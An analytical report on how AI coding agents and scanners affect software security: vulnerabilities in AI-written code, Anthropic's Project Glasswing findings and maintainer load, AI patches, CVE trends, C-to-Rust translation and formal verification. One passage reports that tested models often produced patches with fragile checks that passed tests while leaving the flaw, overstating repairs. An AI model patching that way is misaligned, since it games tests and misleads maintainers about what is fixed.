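As an invented example, if code contains five risky tasks per 1,000 lines, the AI fails 44% of them and reviewers miss half of the resulting flaws, then 1.1 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines reach users. If reviewers have much more code to read and miss 80% of the flaws, that rises to about 1.8, even though the AI's failure rate hasn't changed. A new model that failed only 28% of the tasks would bring it back to 1.1. Better models could therefore write safer code for each task without making the code that reaches users any safer.

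The number of pull requests also matters, because Kraishan's rates are per pull request. Demirer and colleagues estimated that this number had grown about 2.5 times for the developers they studied. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical team.

| Invented team | Pull requests | With a security smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 4.6 |
| Afterwards, agents write everything | 250 | 7.3 |
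| Afterwards, people still write 100 | 250 | 9.0 |

In both later cases, smells per pull request fall but the total number of smells rises. If agents write everything, the total is lower than before only if the number of pull requests grows by less than about 59%. A smell isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and the agents in that data are out of date, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

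Copying from existing code complicates the calculation. Researchers warn that each copied flaw could become a model for the next, in a cycle that worsens over time. Their figures suggest that the cycle may have a limit, if GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rises in a straight line from 9% when all the similar code nearby is secure to 58% when none of it is.

In a project where half of such code is insecure, the agent would then fail about 34% of the time, so its additions would be more secure than the existing code. Where only 5% is insecure, it would fail about 11% of the time and make the project worse. At roughly 18%, its additions would be about as insecure as the existing code. The straight line is a guess, and the 18% applies only to places where programmers had made a mistake before. But on these assumptions, agents would gradually make a well-kept project less secure and a badly kept one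 more secure, while adding new vulnerabilities to both for as long as they added code.

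## Using AI to find and fix flaws in existing software

Coding agents can add vulnerabilities to a project, but they can also search it for existing ones. The fullest public record of this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released publicly because attackers could misuse it. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. Anthropic's figures track flaws from discovery to repair and show where the process stalls.

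### Discovery

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The two versions were released close together, so most of the increase probably came from better searching, not from a sudden rise in coding mistakes.

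It's less clear how much of this required the new model. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself says that many generally available models can find large numbers of them. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities language models found on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

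Somebody still has to choose which projects to scan and pay for the computing, but finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck.

### Confirmation and reporting

The model produces candidates, which may be false alarms or harmless bugs. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce candidates, rate their severity and write reports for the projects' maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, archives some of the first reports.

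| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, only a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of them to be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the process, and it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

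AI makes it easier to confirm a flaw, since a model can write a small program that triggers it. It is worse at judging how much a flaw matters. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

In response to a shortage of reviewers, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) offers enrolled projects free scans and sends them the results without human review. Anthropic recommends it for projects that already keep up with serious reports. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings before the service opened in October. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out without an independent check. Skipping review is faster, but it moves the sorting from paid firms to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

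### Reported but not marked as fixed

The security company VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion from Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that removing duplicates and withdrawn findings reduced the ledger from 7,349 entries to 5,276. Of these, only 217 (4%) had the status "fixed". Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but did not have that status, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

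*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the ledger with the dashboard and finds that Anthropic knows of patches for 629 flaws, of which the ledger records only 217 as patched. The ledger apparently still counts the other 412 as reported. If so, recording delays explain about 8% of the 4,866 flaws listed as reported, and most of the gap is real because the remaining 4,454 have no known patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 from the 421 Garrity saw in September, so nearly all of the apparent standstill was a delay in recording fixes.

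Such a delay has ordinary causes. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and it doesn't name a project or flaw there until the disclosure period ends, usually about 45 days after a patch comes out. The dashboard's count may also be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself.

Not all of the 4,454 flaws have been neglected. Reporters usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing details. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported or fixed flaws in early September and about 5,100 in November, so more than half of the reports may have been too recent for a patch to be overdue. Some of the unreviewed reports will be wrong, and maintainers will decide not to act on others. The share of reports patched within 90 days would be a fairer measure than either 4% or 12%.

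In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched bugs, which leaves out the slowest cases. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down.

Firms repairing their own code moved much faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a firm can tell its own programmers to fix a flaw, while outsiders who report one have to wait for a volunteer.

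Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project, KIberschutz, has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its staff check every finding and attach proof before a maintainer sees it. Glasswing sent about as many reports per project, between seven and eight on average. But KIberschutz is far smaller, and it may have picked more responsive projects.

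### The load on maintainers

The best account of what it is like to receive AI-written reports of software flaws comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2025, many of the AI-written reports that open-source projects received were nonsense. By late 2026, the typical report was much better, but there were far more of them.

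The curl project received 45 vulnerability reports at once on 5 November, after it enrolled in Anthropic's service (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck had cited an interim count in which curl decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, which makes the scanner sound worse than it was. The scanner identified a genuine problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

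At that 11% rate, if each report takes three hours to assess (an invented figure), the project spends 27 hours for every vulnerability it confirms, before anybody has fixed anything. AI has made reports almost effortless to produce, but it hasn't made them nearly as easy to read. Longer reports take more time to assess, and Stenberg finds the AI-written ones excessively long.

Maintainers can't ignore the reports. In September the same scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

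Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, while it still handles severe flaws in private. Stenberg says an "avalanche" of reports had pushed the main maintainers to their limits, and hopes outsiders will help assess and repair the less severe flaws. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them, so a shortage of maintainers has led directly to a small loss of security.

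AI has moved human effort on curl towards security, though the maintainers didn't plan this. Much of that effort goes into sorting reports, and some goes into minor faults that no user has encountered.

### AI-written patches

A good patch removes the cause of a flaw, covers every way to reach it and leaves the rest of the program working. AI can draft a patch in minutes. Several of the reports to curl included a proposed patch, and a few of those patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

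Acceptance rates for AI-written fixes are scarce. The best figure is still from Siddiq and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged 54% of agents' vulnerability fixes in early 2025 data. We can't calculate a rate for Anthropic's 2,100 patches because Anthropic didn't say how many fixes the tool had proposed.

A merged patch may also be a bad one. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 repaired six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place.

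The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and deliberately chose hard cases. In some trials they also gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. Their results therefore don't measure how often AI would fail on a routine flaw, and newer models may do better. They do show why passing the tests isn't enough to confirm a fix. If a team accepts 100 patches and 20 of them only hide the flaw, its records will show 100 repairs when only 80 flaws are gone. People may also stop looking for the 20 that remain.

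AI can help catch such mistakes too. Stenberg says whenever curl's developers publish a set of fixes, researchers immediately run AI models over them to look for omissions and similar flaws elsewhere. The developers hope that working in public will get them that scrutiny before they ship the fix.

### Release and installation

Once a patch exists, users need to hear about it. Many rely on GitHub's database of security advisories, because an advisory that GitHub has reviewed can trigger automatic alerts in projects that use the affected component. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories for 2026 up to 23 September in *Agents on the Patch Path*, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each full year from 2023 to 2025.

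They then searched the code changes cited in the advisories for signs of AI use. In 448 cases, nearly all from 2026, a change carried a direct sign of an agent, such as a message crediting Claude or Copilot. This count is a minimum because developers can use an agent without leaving a trace. The share of advisories with signs of AI use rose during the year, to between 6% and 10% a month from July to September.

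These data can't show whether agents speed up repair. Segal and colleagues measured the time from an advisory's first publication to GitHub's review of it, not how long a developer took to write the patch after learning of the flaw. An agent could cut patch-writing from a week to an hour without changing the measured time. The data also leave out repairs that agents attempted and abandoned, and a cited change may be a test or a release note rather than the fix.

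Advisories also queue for review. For those that projects publish on GitHub themselves, the median wait rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September, which GitHub blames on the volume of advisories. Advisories with signs of AI use were reviewed no faster, and on this route they were slightly slower than others published in the same week (a median of 7.4 days compared with 5.3). A project could therefore use AI to fix a flaw quickly and still leave users waiting weeks for an alert.

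The last step is for users' IT departments to install the fixes, and their workload is growing too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. One update can deliver many fixes, so the work grows more slowly than the number of fixes, but each organisation still has to check that the update doesn't break anything. Operators of power plants and hospitals often take even longer to install updates.

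### Reading the rise in CVEs

The public register received more than 100,000 CVEs between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

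A rising CVE count can mean that software is getting safer, because a CVE records when somebody discloses a flaw, not when a programmer created it. Suppose a program contains 100 unknown vulnerabilities and nobody adds new code. If people using AI find and fix 40 of them in a year instead of the usual 5, the number of CVEs is eight times higher, but the program ends the year with 60 vulnerabilities instead of 95.

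The count would also rise if programmers were writing more flawed code, or if reporters were getting CVEs for smaller problems. Stenberg says curl can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and get a CVE from someone else. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how old and how serious the flaws are, and how many have a patch. For example, repairing a 2015 flaw in 2026 improves security even if it raises the count.

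Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, while the number of recorded flaws has roughly doubled. On these figures, the number of exploited flaws rose from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. This suggests the surge has done some harm, although better detection of attacks could account for part of the increase.

VulnCheck attributes 442 of 2026's CVEs to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. At the average rate, attackers would have used about six. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attacks would also be rare if maintainers patched the flaws before anybody published them, and the numbers are too small to settle the question. The 442 are about 0.5% of the year's CVEs, so Anthropic's credited findings directly account for very little of the surge, though flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own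 products may not be credited to Anthropic.

### Whether old flaws will run out

Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, with important code much better protected than it is today. The argument is that a program has a finite amount of code and so a finite number of flaws, and a proper repair removes a flaw for good. Defenders can also scan a program before releasing it, which leaves attackers only the flaws that were missed. The falling rate of flaw reports for OpenBSD's original code fits this argument.

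The usual reply is that new code refills the stock. Both can be true, and a simple formula shows which effect wins. If a project adds a constant number of vulnerabilities each year and removes a constant share of its stock, the stock settles at:

> Long-run stock = new vulnerabilities per year ÷ share removed per year

| Invented project | New per year | Share removed per year | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|
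| Before AI | 200 | 20% | 1,000 |
| AI improves search and repair | 200 | 60% | 333 |
| AI also leads to 2.5 times as many new flaws | 500 | 60% | 833 |
| AI leads to 4 times as many new flaws | 800 | 60% | 1,333 |

Defenders gain if the share of flaws they remove grows by a larger factor than the number of new flaws. The old flaws run out in every row, but newer ones replace them.

The formula holds only if people can repair all the vulnerabilities AI finds. If the project's maintainers can fix only 300 a year and 500 new ones appear, the stock grows by 200 a year, however good the search is. A project in that position would improve its security more by adding a maintainer than by adding another scanner.

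How many flaws can be found also depends on who is looking. After Mozilla had searched Firefox with one model, a newer model found ten times as many vulnerabilities. Curl's developers have been improving their code for almost thirty years, yet they confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in roughly the first eleven months of 2026, and Stenberg sees no end to the reports. Most of the recent ones are minor, so the dangerous flaws could still run out well before the trivial ones.

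The overlap between independent searches could be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams working independently each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at 100 × 100 ÷ 50, or 200. If only 5 are the same, the estimate is 2,000. It will be too low if both teams find the same easy flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so some overlap exists. But nobody has published the totals needed for the calculation. The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger can't be used for it, because they come from Anthropic's own models finding the same flaw more than once.

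Agents could also reduce the number of new flaws by reviewing their own code before release. If they caught roughly 70% of the flaws, the share they recognised in the experiments on copied vulnerabilities, and developers fixed those, the project with 500 new vulnerabilities a year would release only 150. Its long-run stock of vulnerabilities would fall from 833 to 250, though false alarms would take some of the developers' time.

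## Using AI to rewrite and verify old code

Scanning and patching deal with vulnerabilities one at a time. Developers can also rule out a whole class of them, either by translating a program into a memory-safe language or by *formal verification*, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Both have cost too much for most old software. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. AI can now translate a line for a few cents, but someone still has to show that the new program does what the old one did.

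### Why C is hard to translate

A C program reaches much of its data through *pointers*, which are memory addresses. A pointer doesn't record how much memory it points to, which part of the program should free that memory, or whether other pointers point to the same place. Programmers must track this themselves, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data.

In Rust, each piece of data has one *owner*, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other code can *borrow* the data, but while one borrower can change it, no other code may read or change it. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks these rules.

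This C function adds an amount to a total twice:

```c
void add_twice(int *total, int *amount) {
    *total += *amount;
    *total += *amount;
}
```

If the total is 1 and the amount is a separate 1, the result is 3. But C also lets a caller pass the same address for both. The first addition then changes the total to 2, which changes the amount to 2 as well, and the result is 4. The obvious Rust version begins like this:

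```rust
fn add_twice(total: &mut i32, amount: &i32)
```

The compiler will reject any call that uses one variable for both. If a translator copied the amount first, the program would compile, but the answer would change from 4 to 3. To translate the function correctly, the translator has to check every call to it and work out what the original programmer wanted.

Rust code marked "unsafe" can use C-style *raw pointers*, which the compiler doesn't check, so a program written in Rust can still have most of C's memory errors.

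### Rule-based tools and AI

C2Rust, the best-known rule-based translator, produces Rust that relies heavily on unsafe code. In Wallach's example, it turns a three-line C program that prints a greeting into more than 30 lines of mostly unsafe Rust. The translation follows the original so closely that it still crashes if the user leaves out the name. A short handwritten version prints an empty name instead.

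AI models can restructure a program so that it fits Rust's rules, but they make less predictable mistakes. According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, relying on AI alone leads to compiler errors and invented behaviour, so the company is combining AI with rule-based analysis. Levine's *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes another combination, in which a tool produces bad Rust and a language model then improves it.

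*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters often have to process input from strangers, so memory errors in them are particularly dangerous.

The Reboot system first removes features from the C program one or a few at a time. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, this continues until the program can only print a piece of text. AI agents translate that tiny version into Rust, then restore the features in 16 steps. At each step, other agents test and review the whole program before the work continues. A person steps in when the agents get stuck, which happened 29 times across the six programs and took about five minutes each time.

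All six translations passed every test that the agents had been given. The researchers then ran tests that the agents had never seen.

| Program | Lines of C | Hidden tests passed | AI cost | Cost per line of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 79% | $714 | 11¢ |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 79% | $463 | 6¢ |
| wren | 8,325 | 92% | $950 | 11¢ |
| picoc | 8,486 | 70% | $971 | 11¢ |
| mujs | 17,090 | 75% | $958 | 6¢ |
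| pocketpy | 23,271 | 62% | $1,782 | 8¢ |

None of the translations contained unsafe code, and together they were about 17% longer than the C code. C2Rust's versions were 3.4 times as long as the C and declared about 25,000 raw pointers. They passed all the original tests for four programs, nearly all for mujs and none for picoc.

To measure the effect on security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. Fourteen disappeared, and four turned into less serious failures, mostly crashes. The other two remained. Both let an attacker crash the program by making it use up its stack, a limited area of memory, and Rust doesn't prevent that.

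The added safety also slowed the programs down. Five of the six translations were between 28% and 51% slower than the original C code on a typical test, although nobody had tried to optimise them.

The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and translated each program only once, so a newer model would probably do better. But failing a quarter of the hidden tests is a lot for a program that people depend on. It's also a reason to trust the provided tests less, since they covered 74% to 88% of the lines of C and still missed these errors.

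### Testing whether the new program matches the old one

Some of the differences that tests miss will be harmless, but others could be new vulnerabilities, such as a translated login check that accepts an expired password. Rust's compiler can't catch this error because the code is still memory-safe.

The usual way to check a rewrite is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. In *differential fuzzing*, a tool generates huge numbers of random or damaged inputs for this comparison. Google's security team used it when rewriting giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust with AI. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes the project. The Rust version ran as fast as the C version, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), but the AI translation still needed human oversight.

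Another method replaces the C gradually. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes an Intel tool that translates one function or data structure at a time. It connects each translated piece to the remaining C through a small wrapper, then runs the project's tests on the combined code. If a test fails, the tool tries again, so errors don't build up unnoticed.

They also tried the tool without tests, on a program of about 112,000 lines of C built on libgit2, a library for managing versions of code. The translation cost about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces, or just over 2 cents a line. The resulting Rust compiled and contained no unsafe code, but the command that shows who wrote each line of a file crashed at once. One cause was that the code compared two memory addresses instead of the values stored there. The AI had also left several file functions empty, which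 the compiler allows.

Repairing this took $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of human work. The program then ran its benchmark script without crashing, and the previously broken command gave exactly the right output on one large project. The low cost is encouraging, but the check covered only a few functions in the 116,000 lines of Rust.

Many old programs lack good tests, but AI can write those too. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 small C libraries at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The tests exercised a median of 91% of the *branches*, the points where a program can go one way or another. Arvinte and Cornelius found them as useful for guiding translation as tests written by experts. Each library had at most 3,500 lines, so the result may not hold for large programs.

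Attacks on C programs often work by triggering behaviour that the C language leaves undefined. A Rust translation shouldn't reproduce that behaviour, so Intel's tests check only behaviour that C defines. But a flaw in the program's logic, such as a forgotten permission check, is well-defined behaviour, so a faithful translation will copy it.

### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

The Intel and Galois projects belong to TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, which Wallach manages at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program aims to automatically produce Rust of the quality that a skilled Rust developer would write, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*. Six teams started work in June 2025, and Wallach said in a 2026 talk that it was too early to pick a winner.

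The Intel results from August 2026 suggest that translating small programs is nearly a solved problem. The programme's evaluators chose 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines that use pointers in awkward ways. Using feedback from tests, Intel's tool produced translations that passed every test for 75 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 with GPT-5.4. However, some projects had only one test, and the same tests were used to guide and judge the translations, so the Reboot result is a reason to expect some hidden errors.

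Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the new code is equivalent to the old than to translate it. TRACTOR will succeed only if developers trust the new code enough to abandon the old, which Wallach calls "a high bar".

### The Great Refactor at $1 a line

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes a temporary nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would cost about $100 million, or $1 a line, which is a thousandth of the industry estimate for rewriting code.

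| Item | Cost over five years | Per line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Rust engineers to validate translations | $21.0 million | 21¢ |
| 28 other staff | $48.9 million | 49¢ |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10.0 million | 10¢ |
| Rent, legal costs, travel and other overheads | $8.3 million | 8¢ |
| AI services | $5.0 million | 5¢ |
| Outside security testing | $5.0 million | 5¢ |
| Total | $98.2 million | 98¢ |

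The estimate of AI costs is reliable. Translating 100 million lines would cost about $2.3 million at the Intel tool's price and about $8 million at Reboot's average of 8 cents a line. Even the higher price would add only 3% to the total.

Human review is a much tighter constraint. Fifteen engineers working for five years supply 75 person-years, so each engineer would have to validate 1.3 million lines a year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 740 lines an hour, or one every five seconds. If engineers could carefully read 100 lines an hour (an invented but generous speed), the job would take about 556 person-years and cost $156 million, more than the whole budget.

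The plan therefore works only if engineers don't read most of the code. Bradley and Sastry intend to build automatic checks, with experts as a final layer. The Reboot experiment gives a rough idea of the work involved. One researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing the hidden tests, a rate of 590 to 1,180 lines of C an hour. The budget could just about pay for testing at that rate, but the tests found errors in all six programs, which someone would then have to fix.

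Upkeep gets the least money. The $2 million a year in grants would pay for about seven full-time maintainers at the proposal's own rates, or one for every 14 million lines. The plan presumably relies on existing maintainers, many of them unpaid, to carry on, and the grants stop after five years. Rust has a similar problem. Beránek (2026) reports in *How to fund Rust contributors* that volunteers do a large share of the work on the language, some burn out, and the workload grows as more people adopt it.

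Against these costs, Bradley and Sastry expect savings of about $2 billion. They assume that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of them at $4.8 million per incident, and that 70% are memory errors. The expected cost of one vulnerability is then:

> $3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities. That implies roughly one vulnerability of any kind for every 1,000 lines, which is plausible for new C code but probably too high for old libraries whose worst flaws people have already fixed. But a flaw in a popular library can cause far more than one incident. The 2014 Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up.

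On the same assumptions, the project breaks even if it prevents about 3,600 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or one for every 27,500 lines. It would still pay for itself if the true density were a tenth of the one assumed. The benefit depends on people installing the new libraries, which operators of old equipment may not do. The estimate also ignores AI scanning, which could remove many of the same flaws without a rewrite.

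The money has not arrived on anything like this scale. In a January call for more such projects, IFP (2026), the nonprofit that published the proposal, reported that Bradley had secured grants from IFP and other charities to explore founding an organisation for this work. IFP gave no amounts and mentioned no government funding for the project. For comparison, *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) reports that an existing charity programme for memory safety announced a renewed grant of $100,000 for 2026. At $1 a line, that would cover a thousandth of the target.

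A smaller project might achieve much of the benefit. Wallach would start with *parsers*, the code that reads files and messages from outside, and suggests hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++ programs. If that is even roughly right, the order in which people translate code matters more than how many lines they translate. Bradley and Sastry also put parsers near the top of their list.

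### What remains after translation

Safe Rust prevents memory errors and stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. These guarantees depend on a correct compiler and on outside components that are free of memory errors. Code that controls hardware directly usually needs some unsafe Rust, and some devices have no Rust compiler.

Memory errors are usually estimated to make up 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Translating these programs into Rust does not address the other 30%, which includes missing permission checks and SQL injection. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to shift towards these flaws and towards tricking people. They cite the 2021 Log4j flaw to show how badly maintained important libraries can be, but that flaw was in Java code and was not a memory error, so translation into Rust would not have fixed it.

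Translation can still do a lot of good despite these limits. If a library has 100 vulnerabilities and a translation removes 70, the translation would have to introduce more than 70 new ones to leave a larger total. But the new logic errors may be harder to find than the memory errors they replace, because standard tools detect many memory errors automatically, while only someone who knows what the program is for can recognise a wrong permission.

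That makes the shortage of Rust experts more serious, since they have to judge both the language and the program. Bradley and Sastry quote a software company's remark that C++ programmers outnumber Rust programmers by a thousand to one. The ratio isn't an actual count, but Bradley and Sastry agree that expertise is often a bottleneck. Wallach thinks Rust programmers are getting easier to hire or train as the language becomes more popular.

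Maintainers may not want the new code. Reboot replaced mujs's method of reclaiming memory, which removed one of the old vulnerabilities, but somebody who has worked on the C for ten years would have to learn how the new program works. A C2Rust translation keeps the familiar structure but also most of the danger. If maintainers reject the rewrite and others adopt it, two versions will exist, and people will have to make many repairs twice. Bradley and Sastry propose involving maintainers early and paying some of them, which seems essential to the plan.

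### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification can rule out flaws that memory safety doesn't prevent. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. They then prove that every possible run of the program satisfies it, whereas a test checks only particular inputs. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof.

The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed a proof of about 8,700 lines of C in 2009. The proof took about 11 person-years, or 20 including the tools the team built. The Great Refactor budgets $308,000 a year, including benefits, for a verification expert. At that rate, seL4's proof would cost between $390 and $710 a line. The budget includes three of these experts, who at seL4's pace could verify about 12,000 of the project's 100 million lines in five years.

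AI suits verification partly because a proof checker rejects incorrect proofs, whoever wrote them. Nobody has to read an AI-written proof line by line, as they might AI-translated code. If a model needs a thousand attempts, that takes more computing time but doesn't make the final proof less reliable.

How much AI has lowered costs is harder to establish for real software than for translation. Galois' *Using GPT-4 to Assist in C to Rust Translation* describes an early experiment in which a tool built around GPT-4 rewrote 2,900 lines of open-source code and verified the changes. Its author had also used language models to help prove that code was free of memory errors. Under TRACTOR, Galois now wants to prove that translated programs behave exactly like the originals.

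Another TRACTOR team has $5 million for a similar goal. One of its leaders calls the translation problem "complex and unsolved" in Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. The descriptions of both projects state aims but give no cost per line to compare with seL4's.

These projects use the old C program as the specification, which avoids much of the work of writing one. This helps when nobody has written down what the program should do. But a proof that the Rust matches the C does not show that the C was correct. If the old program shows one patient's records to another, a Rust version proven to match it will too.

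A new specification can be wrong too. Suppose a hospital specifies that its system must never show a record to a doctor who isn't assigned to the patient. A system that shows no records to anybody satisfies this, and so does one that lets any staff member assign themselves to any patient. An AI could prove that either program meets the specification, but someone who knows how the hospital works would have to notice what the specification left out.

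Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything beneath the program. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. An attacker can therefore exploit a flaw in the processor to compromise a program that has been proven correct.

Translating code into Rust and verifying it work well together because safe Rust already rules out most memory errors, so people verifying a Rust program can concentrate on proving that it does what it is supposed to do. Bradley and Sastry therefore see translation as a step towards verification. It would make sense to begin with small, critical parts such as login and encryption code, where a few thousand proved lines could protect a much larger system.

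### Whether anyone will pay without a subsidy

For a firm that owns its code, translation may already be worth the cost. Translating a program the size of Intel's example would cost about $2,500, and reading all of the resulting Rust at 100 lines an hour would add about $180,000. Bradley and Sastry assume a serious incident costs $4.8 million. At that price, the work would pay for itself if it lowered the total chance of an incident by about four percentage points. Retraining and delayed features would raise that threshold, while automatic tests would lower it.

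Some companies already pay to have old code rewritten. Google rewrote giflib itself, and Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, is funding a three-year PhD on translating hundreds of thousands of lines of C to Rust (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*). Both are technology companies with programmers who can judge the result.

Cheaper AI will not help much more with projects that can't pay for a rewrite. If the Great Refactor's AI services were free, its cost would fall only from 98 cents a line to 93. A reliable way to check translations automatically would save far more, because it would reduce the review that makes careful work so expensive.

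Dnsmasq, a program that helps devices find addresses on a network, runs in home routers, Android phones and most versions of Linux. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed several memory errors in it. Every company that ships it would benefit from a safe version, but each could wait for another to pay to have it reviewed.

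## What decides how much a software firm spends on security

The dnsmasq problem is an example of what economists call an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. In security it is usually a harm. In 2000, Camp and Wolfram compared vulnerabilities to air pollution, according to *Information Security Economics*. Someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, and neither does someone who burns coal. AI makes security work cheaper, but it doesn't change who is harmed when that work isn't done.

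### Who bears the loss

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. According to Anderson's later history, *Security Economics*, people often date the field from this paper.

Its first example is fraud at cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

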